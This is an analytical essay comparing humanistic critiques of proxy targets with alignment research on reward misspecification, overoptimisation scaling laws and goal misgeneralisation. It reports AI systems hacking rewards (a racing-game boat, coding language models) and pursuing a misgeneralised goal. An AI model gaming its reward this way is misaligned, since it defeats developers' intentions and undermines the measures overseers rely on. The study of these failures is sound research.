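# Do humanistic critiques of optimisation and technical AI alignment describe the same misspecification problem?

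## What it would mean for the two accounts to describe the same problem

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. One long-standing worry in the field is that developers train a system to raise a number that only roughly matches what they want, so the system can score well and still fail to do it. Critical theorists, philosophers and scholars who study science as a social activity have for decades made a similar-sounding complaint about schools, universities and governments that chase targets. Whether these are one problem or several depends on what "the same problem" means.

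### A department that counts its papers

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes a university department that wants to do good research but counts its publications because good research is hard to measure. At first the research improves along with the count. But time is limited, and the staff start to trade away qualities that the count leaves out, such as originality and significance. Eventually they publish many variations on one paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

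The *true target* is what the people concerned want or value, here good research. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for it, here the number of publications. The *objective* is whatever the department in fact works to increase. Here the proxy is also the objective, but it need not be. If a librarian counts the department's papers out of curiosity, the count is a proxy for its research, and it becomes an objective only when someone uses it to award posts. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a process searches for whatever raises the objective. The pressure is low if the count just appears in a yearly newsletter, but high if jobs depend on it, because clever people will then look for ways to split one paper into four.

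Counting can still be sensible. As Neth points out, people often need a proxy because the thing they value is too complicated to measure, and some mismatch between the two is normal. The problem to explain is *proxy failure*, where pursuing the proxy makes things worse by the standard of the true target. Alignment researchers have built formal models of when that happens.

### Training by reward

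Many machine-learning systems get their objectives in a similar way to the department. In *reinforcement learning*, developers write a rule that assigns a number, the *reward*, to what the system does, and their intentions affect training only through that number. After the system acts and receives a reward, a training procedure adjusts the system's internal settings to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats, often millions of times.

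The rule for a board game is easy to write, with one point for a win and none for a loss. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for "give a helpful answer", so developers of chatbots usually learn the reward from human ratings. People mark which of two answers they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

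The rater's choice stands in for what would help the user, and the reward model's score stands in for the rater's choice. A rater may choose a flattering answer that is no use, and an answer that no rater would have picked may score well because the reward model overvalues some odd feature of it. *Reward misspecification* is the general term for a mismatch between the reward developers use to train a system and the true target. *Reward hacking* is gaining a high reward in ways that do not serve that target. The department's four thin papers look like a human version of reward hacking, but how far the resemblance goes is disputed.

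### Goodhart's law and its several wordings

Both groups often cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography of its conference volumes, the law was first mentioned in a paper on British monetary management that Goodhart contributed to a Sydney conference in July 1975.

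In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart explains what prompted the law. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the quantity of money in the economy. Each country chose the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Oil shocks and a property boom and bust explained some of the breakdown, but it seemed worst in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recalls that he meant this as a humorous throwaway line, based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

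Goodhart's original claim is narrower than its later fame suggests. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates it with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April are genuinely correlated with weddings in June and, more loosely, with births a year or so later. Suppose a government then restricts the sale of rings to slow population growth. Couples will marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation will collapse. Nobody has gamed a score, but the correlation depended on how people behaved under the old policy, and the new policy changed that behaviour.

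Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who wanted governments to test their programmes by experiment, took a different approach to the problem in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976; reissued as Campbell, 2011). He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the two men with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first. The paper contains two of what Campbell calls "pessimistic laws". The first is that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The second is that the indicator will also become more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

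Police work supplies an example of each. Where the public judges a force by its clearance rate, the proportion of crimes it solves, officers can corrupt the figure by leaving complaints unrecorded until they have solved them. The measure can also corrupt justice itself, since a burglar caught in the act can get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which, in the view of the researcher on whom Campbell relies, he never committed. Campbell also compares Chicago's vote count with its census. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count and few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. He thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently the census had played no part in political decisions. He calls his own evidence predominantly anecdotal.

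Neither of them wrote the sentence that most people now know as Goodhart's law. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, drawing on Hoskin, wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her article, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), is about audit in British universities, and her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects that grade, the less it distinguishes one student from another. The line that alignment researchers like to quote therefore came from a humanistic critic writing about institutions much like the department above. Neth, who works with a model from alignment research, states the law in Strathern's words but cites Goodhart's 1975 paper for them.

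The shared sentence has been used to make different claims, so it does not prove that the two accounts share a problem. Goodhart's claim was about a forecasting relationship that failed when policy relied on it, and Campbell's was about people with something at stake who distort both the figure and the work behind it. Strathern goes further in her abstract, describing an audit that "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". On the alignment side, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between an optimiser's intended goal and its proxy. They warn that later writers have stretched the older terms until their meaning is unclear, and that the paper's own categories do not match the original discussions.

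"Alignment" is even more misleading. A university manager who talks of aligning staff with the department's strategy means getting people to serve the objective, while an alignment researcher means getting a system to serve the true target. In the department that counts papers, the manager's kind of alignment does damage when it succeeds. Readers can also miss a similarity because the terms differ. "Corruption pressures" and "reward hacking" have no words in common but may describe much of the same problem.

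### Who the two groups are

Alignment researchers are mostly computer scientists and mathematicians, with some philosophers. They work in AI companies, universities and non-profit institutes, and they argue with models and experiments. "Humanistic critics" is a label of convenience for a looser group. Some are critical theorists, who follow a tradition of German social philosophers who distrusted *instrumental reason*, or reasoning about the best means to an end without examining the end. Others work in *science and technology studies* (STS), the social study of how people make science, technology and measurements, and what effects these have. Still others are philosophers such as C. Thi Nguyen, whose term *value capture* describes an agent who adopts a simplified value from outside without adapting it and lets it dominate their reasoning.

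Humanistic critics and alignment researchers each disagree among themselves, and a comparison that ignores this will go wrong. The alignment model that Neth examines, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, assumes that people have a true utility function, a rule that assigns a value to any state of the world, but cannot write it down. In another alignment paper, *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) is far less confident that such a definite target exists. Worley argues that people may not know the extent of their own values, that those values may be inconsistent, and that different people's values conflict. Drawing on earlier work on value learning, Worley adds that no system can infer values from human behaviour without some prior assumption about what counts as good or rational. Worley recommends building systems that stay uncommitted on whether moral facts exist.

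The critics also differ among themselves. On Neth's reading, Nguyen objects that metrics distort values which people care about. Hoskin has a broader target, since he treats the failure of measures as an inevitable consequence of accountability, which he regards as an invention of modernity. Campbell does not fit neatly into either group, because he documented the corruption of indicators while urging far more use of randomised trials to evaluate public programmes.

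### The four tests

Comparing the accounts therefore means going claim by claim through the points where they could differ. Four questions cover most of this comparison.

1. *Structure.* Is there a target, a proxy, and a pressure that separates them?
2. *Target.* Does the account assume a right target that exists apart from the measuring?
3. *Responsibility.* Whose act, or which arrangement, produces the gap?
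4. *Remedy.* If someone specified the objective perfectly, would the complaint disappear?

Two accounts describe the same problem in the full sense if their answers to all four questions are the same. Some answers may well match while others differ, in which case it matters which ones differ.

The structure test is the easiest to pass. The department passes, and so do the central banks, with inflation as the target and a measure of money as the proxy. Passing shows rather little, since such different cases pass, but the test does exclude some complaints. Someone who says that publication counts never had anything to do with good research, or that counting scholarship is vulgar, has not described a pressure that pulled a proxy away from its target. Steele makes a similar distinction in economics, where Goodhart's law applies to genuine regularities and not to spurious ones.

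In Neth's story, the target, good research, has to be a standard independent of the count, or nobody could say that the research had got worse. Campbell's police example also has an independent target, since citizens complain whether or not an officer writes the complaint down, even though there is no independent record to check against. But suppose that thirty years of counting have shaped whom the department hires and what its members sincerely mean by good research. A critic might then say that the measuring helped to make the target, so there is no fixed point from which to measure the gap between target and count. That claim differs from Neth's, and it would be a mistake to translate it into one about a badly chosen proxy. Worley's doubts are different again, because they concern whether anyone can say what the target is, whether or not measuring has changed it.

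Responsibility is harder to assign, even in so small a case. The head of department chose the count, perhaps because a funding body pays by it, and the academics split the papers. The fault may also lie in the arrangement itself, with no individual having done anything unreasonable. *Goodhart's law* adds the authorities that set a target, who want to show that they met it and may hold back from intervening when they notice manipulation. Strathern's article treats universities as more than victims, because higher education had a part in the origins of these assessment practices. Her later essay, *The Tyranny of Transparency* (Strathern, 2000), describes audit as a setting where one kind of reality is "knowingly eclipsed". If the people involved know what the measure leaves out, it is odd to call the gap a slip in specification. With a trained system, the natural first answer is that the developers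 wrote the wrong reward, but that leaves open who set them their task and who gained from a reward that was easy to compute.

We can apply the remedy test by imagining that the department has a meter that measures the true quality of research and that nobody can fool. The complaint that the count missed originality would no longer apply. Reward misspecification would also disappear, by definition, because there would be no mismatch between the measure and the goal. (A trained system could still fail by learning a goal other than the one its reward expressed, but alignment researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* and treat it as a separate fault.) The objection to scholars working for a meter at all would remain in full, as would the question of who had the authority to build it.

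The word "perfectly" matters in that test because both views predict that a merely better measure will also go wrong, so its failure would not separate them. Campbell reports that when an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, they gave quick, useless interviews. Rating them by the number of people they placed in jobs led them to concentrate on the easiest cases and neglect those who most needed help. An engineer can take this as evidence that good proxies are hard to find, and Hoskin could take it as evidence that the search for them is misconceived.

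## How optimising a proxy goes wrong in alignment research

Neth's story about the department illustrates a theorem from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020). The paper models a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf a machine acts, who cannot tell the machine everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that if the principal could write down all of their goals, better optimisation would surely produce better results. That is their answer to the remedy test. They study what happens when the specification is incomplete.

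### A machine that ignores some of what matters

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature the principal cares about. The principal's utility function turns this list into a single number, the state's true value, which rises if one feature increases while the others stay the same. Increasing any feature also takes more resources, and the total used can't exceed a fixed limit. Each feature has a minimum value.

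The principal gives the machine a proxy that depends on only some of the features. The machine changes the world bit by bit, always staying under the ceiling, until it approaches the highest available proxy score. The model includes no other assumptions about how the machine gets there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is finite, the squares of the four quantities can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. As the platform optimises this proxy, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. If no quantity can go below zero, the best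 state has 5 of each, a total of 20. The state that maximises the proxy has about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, a total of about 14.1.

Their first theorem covers all cases of this kind. If the process settles on some state, every feature that the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value there. If diversity were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little without changing the proxy score, because the proxy leaves diversity out. That would reduce the cost and make room under the ceiling to raise revenue a little, which would raise the proxy score, so the process would not have settled. The same argument applies to every other feature that the proxy omits.

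Neth points out that the proof requires only that the proxy increase with the features it includes. The proof therefore also covers a proxy that people do not value at all but chose because it used to correlate with something they value.

The theorem does not show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it may be optimal. For example, suppose true value is x + 2y, x + y can be at most 5, and the proxy is y. Maximising y drives x to its minimum, but this also maximises true value because each unit of y is worth two of x. The case against proxies therefore needs a further premise about how much the omitted features matter.

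### When proxy optimisation leaves things worse

In Neth's example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the true value of a state is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and a state is possible only if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either feature uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a value of about 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Optimising this proxy leads to x at about 4.25 and y at zero, whatever the starting state.

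If the process starts at (3, 3), true value falls from 6 to about 4.25, though not necessarily straight away. The process may first use up the spare resources and only then reduce beauty to increase happiness.

| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The last quarter of a unit of happiness costs two whole units of beauty. The department's history has the same shape.

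Starting from (2, 2), maximising the same proxy leads to the same corner, but true value starts at only 4, so it rises slightly, to about 4.25. This outcome is far from the best state but still better than doing nothing.

A second theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is meant to identify when optimisation must do harm. It assumes a condition that Neth calls Compactness, which requires that, for any level of true value, the set of states that reach it and stay under the cost ceiling is closed and bounded, ignoring the features' lower limits. Loosely, moving far enough in any one direction must eventually either break the ceiling or bring true value below the chosen level. Given Compactness, the theorem guarantees that optimising an incomplete proxy will push true value below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough.

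Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the example satisfies it, yet optimising the proxy from (2, 2) improves the outcome. The guarantee depends on how low the omitted feature can go. In the example, beauty cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage. If it could fall to −10, the same process would end at a true value of about −5.7.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If we choose a level below that limit, every state under the cost ceiling reaches it, and the set of those states is unbounded, which Compactness doesn't allow. Yet proxies can surely fail even when utility has a lower limit. Neth shows this with an S-shaped function that maps x + y to values between 0 and 1 and keeps all the states in the same order. The best state and the proxy's corner stay where they were, and optimising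 the proxy still leads to the corner instead of the best state, but Compactness no longer holds.

He proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to a best possible state, because it sends all the omitted features to their minimums. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the status quo. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

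Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, because the best state contains plenty of beauty. Only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, since no state without beauty is worth more than about 4.25. From either start, optimising the proxy leads to a state worth about 2.4 less than the best one. Compared with the status quo, this is a loss of about 1.75 from (3, 3) and a gain of about 0.25 from (2, 2).

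For the department, Actual Balance means that its papers have some significance now, and that any number of papers with no significance would be worse research than today's. This assumption is plausible for most departments, but people can dispute it in particular cases. A department that has published almost nothing for ten years may be closer to (2, 2), and a publication target might help it. Neth's results also concern only the long run, so they don't indicate how soon the damage comes. The model also leaves out people who respond strategically to the proxy.

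### How much the model assumes about value

A common humanistic objection to this kind of model is that good research and beauty cannot be measured in units, so an account that begins with a utility function is wrong from the start. Neth's conditions weaken this objection because they require less than a utility function normally provides.

Compactness does need something like a measured quantity. Neth proves that it still holds after a change of unit or zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it can fail after a rescaling that preserves only the order of the states, as the S-shaped function shows. Actual Balance still holds after any rescaling that preserves the order, and Neth adds that some pairs of states may have no ranking. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and the others can be in any order or none.

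A critic might say that research has no score, but that this department's research has got worse. Actual Balance relies on the same kind of comparison, so the critic and the modeller can agree that the count did harm without agreeing on how much.

The objection still partly holds. The model treats each feature as a number with a lowest value, but someone can doubt that significance is a quantity and still be quite sure which of two departments does better work. The ordering also stays fixed while the optimisation runs. This matters for the target test because, if counting has changed the department's idea of good research, the model gives no basis for choosing whether to rank the outcome by the old standard or the new one. The technical account does assume a target that exists independently of the measurement, though that target need only be a partial ranking.

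### Four ways for a measure and a goal to come apart

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study proxies that omit part of the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant cover a wider range of failures, sorting Goodhart effects into four kinds by what makes the proxy diverge from the goal.

*Regressional* effects come from ordinary error in the measure. If a university admits the students with the highest marks in one examination, some will have been lucky, so the intake will be less able than its marks suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Extremal* effects arise when selection leads to conditions unlike those in which people first observed the link between the measure and the goal. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so a rule that relates its readings to wind damage may work in ordinary weather but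 fail in a storm.

In the *causal* kind, the regulator's action changes the relationship. A model of wind speeds may correctly identify a good site for windmills, but enough windmills will alter the wind. Steele's wedding rings seem to belong here too, since restricting ring sales removes the connection between rings and births. *Adversarial* effects need a second party with different goals. In the usual example, the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, though Manheim and Garrabrant are cautious about whether this happened. They treat Campbell's law as closest to this kind.

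This classification shows a difference between the two literatures. Campbell's examples, and most stories about gamed targets, are adversarial, and a theory of random error cannot explain cases like the cobras. But the examination would admit some lucky students even if nobody sitting it knew that the marks would count. An account that attributes the failure of measures only to incentives, distrust or audit cannot explain that.

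### Rewards that could be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether optimising a given proxy could make things worse at all, a more cautious question than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. They open with a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonuses instead of following the course, and with universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. These computer scientists treat the machine and the institution as examples of the same problem.

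Their definition compares *policies*, where a policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if some policy does better than another by the proxy but worse by the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each of which has a true value of 1 when clean. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. This proxy is hackable because it reverses the true ranking of the two options. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true ranking of any two choices of rooms, so leaving out the kitchen is harmless.

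The proxy is unhackable only while the robot makes definite choices. Suppose it can also toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. On average, this earns ½ under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders and the proxy is now hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including those that involve chance, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For a finite list of policies, unhackable pairs that meet neither condition always exist.

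The theorem shows that a bad trade exists somewhere among all possible policies, but not that training will find it. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, most of which are nothing to worry about. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They concede that the definition is arguably too strict. They wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, although Neth, writing later, cites evidence that language models now hack rewards in coding. Skalse and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

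### Why the size of the errors matters

The likelihood of a bad trade depends partly on the form of the proxy's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the measure M as the goal G plus an error, ξ. In one of its examples, the goal is being a good scientist and the measure is the number of citations. El-Mhamdi and Hoang select the candidates with the highest measure and examine how the goal changes as the selection tightens. Tighter selection eventually stops helping under a *weak* Goodhart's law and does harm under a *strong* one.

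The outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare. As selection tightens, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates shrinks, but so slowly that the selected candidates' average value on the goal keeps rising. If errors follow a power law, enormous ones are uncommon but do occur. When value on the goal can only lie between 0 and 1, an enormous score must come from an enormous error. As selection tightens in this case, the average value first rises and then falls, until it is no better than under random selection.

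El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for errors with thick tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which is high for a performance indicator, it may be counterproductive to select more tightly than about the top half. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The results can be much worse if the errors depend on the goal. In one constructed case, the errors have the thickest tails where outcomes are worst, and selecting harder makes the expected value of the goal fall without limit.

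El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system whose users come to like what they have already seen. The measure used to choose the system's algorithm underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the highest measure scores 986 on the goal, while the best available scores 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this should not count as compelling evidence about real systems.

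The formula for the goal in that simulation rewards content that is close to the user's tastes after the system has shifted them, so an algorithm gets full credit for satisfying tastes it created. A humanistic critic would object to this goal as well as the measure.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent, and redefines the categories. In the benign case, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among the top scorers, but optimising the proxy still brings the goal to its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. By these definitions, the earlier example in which the goal falls back to the average counts as weak.

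If goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, optimising the proxy is benign, regardless of how goal and error depend on each other. For heavy-tailed errors, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. The goal reaches that minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of what the earlier work would suggest. The danger of a proxy therefore depends on how error and goal vary together, as well as on the thickness of the tail.

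These results contradict the most quoted wordings of Goodhart's law, including Hoskin's claim about *every* measure. If the errors are well behaved, a measure can lose nearly all its power to distinguish between the best candidates and still be worth maximising. Hoskin could reply that errors in social life are seldom well behaved. He may be right, but that is an empirical claim. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research on how common heavy tails are in real applications.

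### What the experiments have measured

To measure overoptimisation in a language model, researchers need a stand-in for the true target, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used this model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

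As optimisation continued, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found formulas that fit both the rise and the fall. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from the original's. The gold reward is d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α sets the early gains and β the later losses. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. They chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then checked it on samples of up to 60,000.

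Larger proxy models and more preference data both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. The size of the model being trained had surprisingly little effect on overoptimisation, which was about the same at 6 billion parameters as at 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues interpret the curve using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Ordinary random error could make the gold reward grow more slowly than the proxy reward, but could not make it fall. They therefore expect the fall to come mainly from extremal effects. For example, a reward model may learn from normal answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were not capable of them, and they warn that the formulas may not hold for models that are.

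The target in this experiment is another model's score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture a second mismatch, between the labels and what people intend. Most of what a humanistic critic would ask about the target concerns that mismatch.

These experiments used older models from the GPT-3 series, but later work has extended them. Some newer training methods learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better in place of the gold reward. Overoptimisation can therefore occur even without an explicit proxy. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback helps, but a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports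 that each round helps less than the last. Gao and colleagues had similarly predicted that the benefit would grow only as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The role of data was the least settled part of the original study. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL divergence that developers allow, whichever is smaller. This formula accounts for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. Developers should therefore allow more optimisation only as the logarithm of their data grows, because beyond that they risk optimising the proxy's mistakes. Taken literally, the rough formula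 means that doubling the gain available from a thousand comparisons would require about a trillion.

The evidence on how model size affects overoptimisation is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares Gao's finding that size has little effect with the results of two other studies. In one, more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In the other, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than a model with 1 billion.

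True reward does not always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues, who identify conditions under which true reward improves throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. If a proxy is wrong by the same amount for every answer, it still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained for legal reasoning, in which the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, with no early improvement. In the structure test, the sign to look for is therefore a proxy that rises without the target, whether or not the target later falls.

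### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In the cases so far, the proxy differs from the true target, but goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the two are the same. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that competently pursue an undesired goal even though their designers' specification was correct. Pursuing that goal led to good results in training but leads to bad results in new situations.

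The standard example is a video game described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). An agent receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin, which is exactly what the designers want. During training the coin is usually at the end of the level. When the designers move it, the agent goes past it to the end. It had learned to reach the end, which earned the same reward in training as collecting the coin. The two faults can also occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

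The agent still moves skilfully through the level, and according to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that may make the failure more dangerous, since an agent that keeps its abilities can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states. Improving its abilities may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions would reduce clumsy mistakes, but would also make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal if its internal standard for judging results is wrong.

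The coin game fits the tests poorly, unlike the rest of the technical account. It has a target, the coin, and reaching the end of the level could pass for a proxy, but the two diverged because somebody moved the coin, not because of optimisation pressure. Perfecting the reward would not help either, because the agent's reward was already perfect. To describe the same fault, a humanistic critique of measurement would have to describe people who fail under a measure that is exactly right.

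In most of the critics' cases, by contrast, people understand the purpose but pursue the measure because they are rewarded for it. Campbell's police officers know that they have left complaints unrecorded, and the academics with their four thin papers presumably know what a good paper looks like.

Nguyen's value capture comes closer, since it concerns what an agent ends up caring about and would persist even if the score were improved. But the captured scholar has adopted the official measure too fully, while the agent in the game never adopted it. A closer human parallel would be a student whose supervisor rightly praises only good work, in a laboratory where all the good work happens to use one technique. The student learns to favour the technique instead of good work, and keeps using it in a field where it is useless. That is a familiar complaint about education and habit, but it gives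 no reason to distrust measurement.

The critics of instrumental reason also describe a failure that would remain even if the score were correct. But they object that nobody examined the goals themselves, whereas the designers of the coin game chose the correct goal and the agent did not learn it in training.

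## The critical-theory charge that modern reason neglects ends

The designers of the coin game chose a goal, and nobody asked them to defend it. Critical theorists think modern societies treat most goals this way. Managers and engineers reason carefully about how to reach a goal, but they take the goal itself from habit, the market or whoever is in charge. Part of this argument comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who made it early in the twentieth century but didn't draw the theorists' conclusion.

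### Weber's two kinds of rationality

Weber defined the *formal rationality* of an economy as the amount of numerical calculation that is technically possible and that people actually carry out. A money economy has the most, because people can express every cost and return in one unit. *Substantive rationality* is how adequately the economy provides a group of people with goods, judged by some set of ultimate values. Weber did not specify the values. He thought the number of possible standards was unlimited, and his examples include social equality, class hierarchy and the power of a state at war.

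The two can diverge even when the accounts are accurate. Firms that calculate profit respond to *effective demand*, meaning wants backed by money, so what they produce depends on who has the money. Suppose grain is short and the owners of racehorses can pay more for it than poor families can. A merchant who sells to the stables has made no error, and better bookkeeping would not change the decision. Someone who thinks families should eat first will call the result a failure. Weber notes that people have sometimes banned the sale of grain during famines. Such bans restrict the market freedom that he thought exact calculation needs.

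Weber held that formal and substantive rationality always conflict in principle, even when they coincide in practice. He thought they had coincided fairly well over the previous few decades, if the standard is providing a bare minimum for the largest possible population. He also expected a planned economy without money to calculate less exactly, so he did not think abolishing markets would end the conflict.

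In Weber's case, profit looks like a proxy for provision. The gap between them existed at the first sale, because the accounts never included the hunger of people who could not pay, so optimisation pressure did not create it. The case therefore resembles an omitted feature in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model more than Campbell's corrupted police figures.

### Horkheimer on reason without ends

In Weber's scheme, people can calculate which means serve a value but cannot calculate which value to hold. In *Eclipse of Reason*, the philosopher Max Horkheimer (1947) regarded this as abandoning half of reason's purpose. What he calls *subjective reason* is the ability to calculate probabilities and so match the right means to a given end. People who rely on it call a thing reasonable if it is useful, ultimately for their own survival or that of their community. *Objective reason* is the older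 idea that the world itself has a rational order, by which people can judge whether an end is reasonable. Plato held this view and argued in the *Republic* that someone who lives by that order also lives happily.

The definition of subjective reason could also describe a planning machine, which works out what actions are likely to bring about an end that someone else has supplied. Horkheimer objects that people now treat this kind of reasoning as the whole of reason. He does not call it false, and he credits it with dissolving superstition. He also accepts that both kinds of reason existed from the beginning.

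If reasoning about means were the whole of reason, people could compare two aims only by asking which better serves a third. A city council could ask whether a tram or a road would shorten journeys more, and whether shorter journeys would help trade. But if someone asked whether more trade was worth the loss of a park, the council would need a further aim to settle the question. Eventually it would reach an aim that it could only adopt or reject, with no further aim to judge it by.

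Horkheimer finds this view in Bertrand Russell, who wrote that a judgement of fact can be true whatever anyone thinks of it, but that he saw no similar property in an ethical judgement. Horkheimer argues that Russell, to be consistent, would have to admit that there are no horrible actions. Russell could answer that he can abhor cruelty without claiming that his abhorrence is true. Horkheimer's political argument is harder to answer. If human rights rest only on people's interests and a powerful group finds dictatorship useful, then "dictatorship is bad" is valid only for those who do not benefit from it, and the only objection left to the group's plan is that it might endanger the group itself.

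### Calculation, exchange and domination

Horkheimer had already developed a broader version of this charge with the philosopher Theodor Adorno. *The Concept of Enlightenment* (Horkheimer and Adorno, 1944) is the opening chapter of their *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they wrote in exile from Nazi Germany. They use "enlightenment" to mean the advance of thought in general, from the earliest myths to modern science. Enlightenment aimed to free people from fear by making them masters of the world, and they want to explain why it ended in catastrophe.

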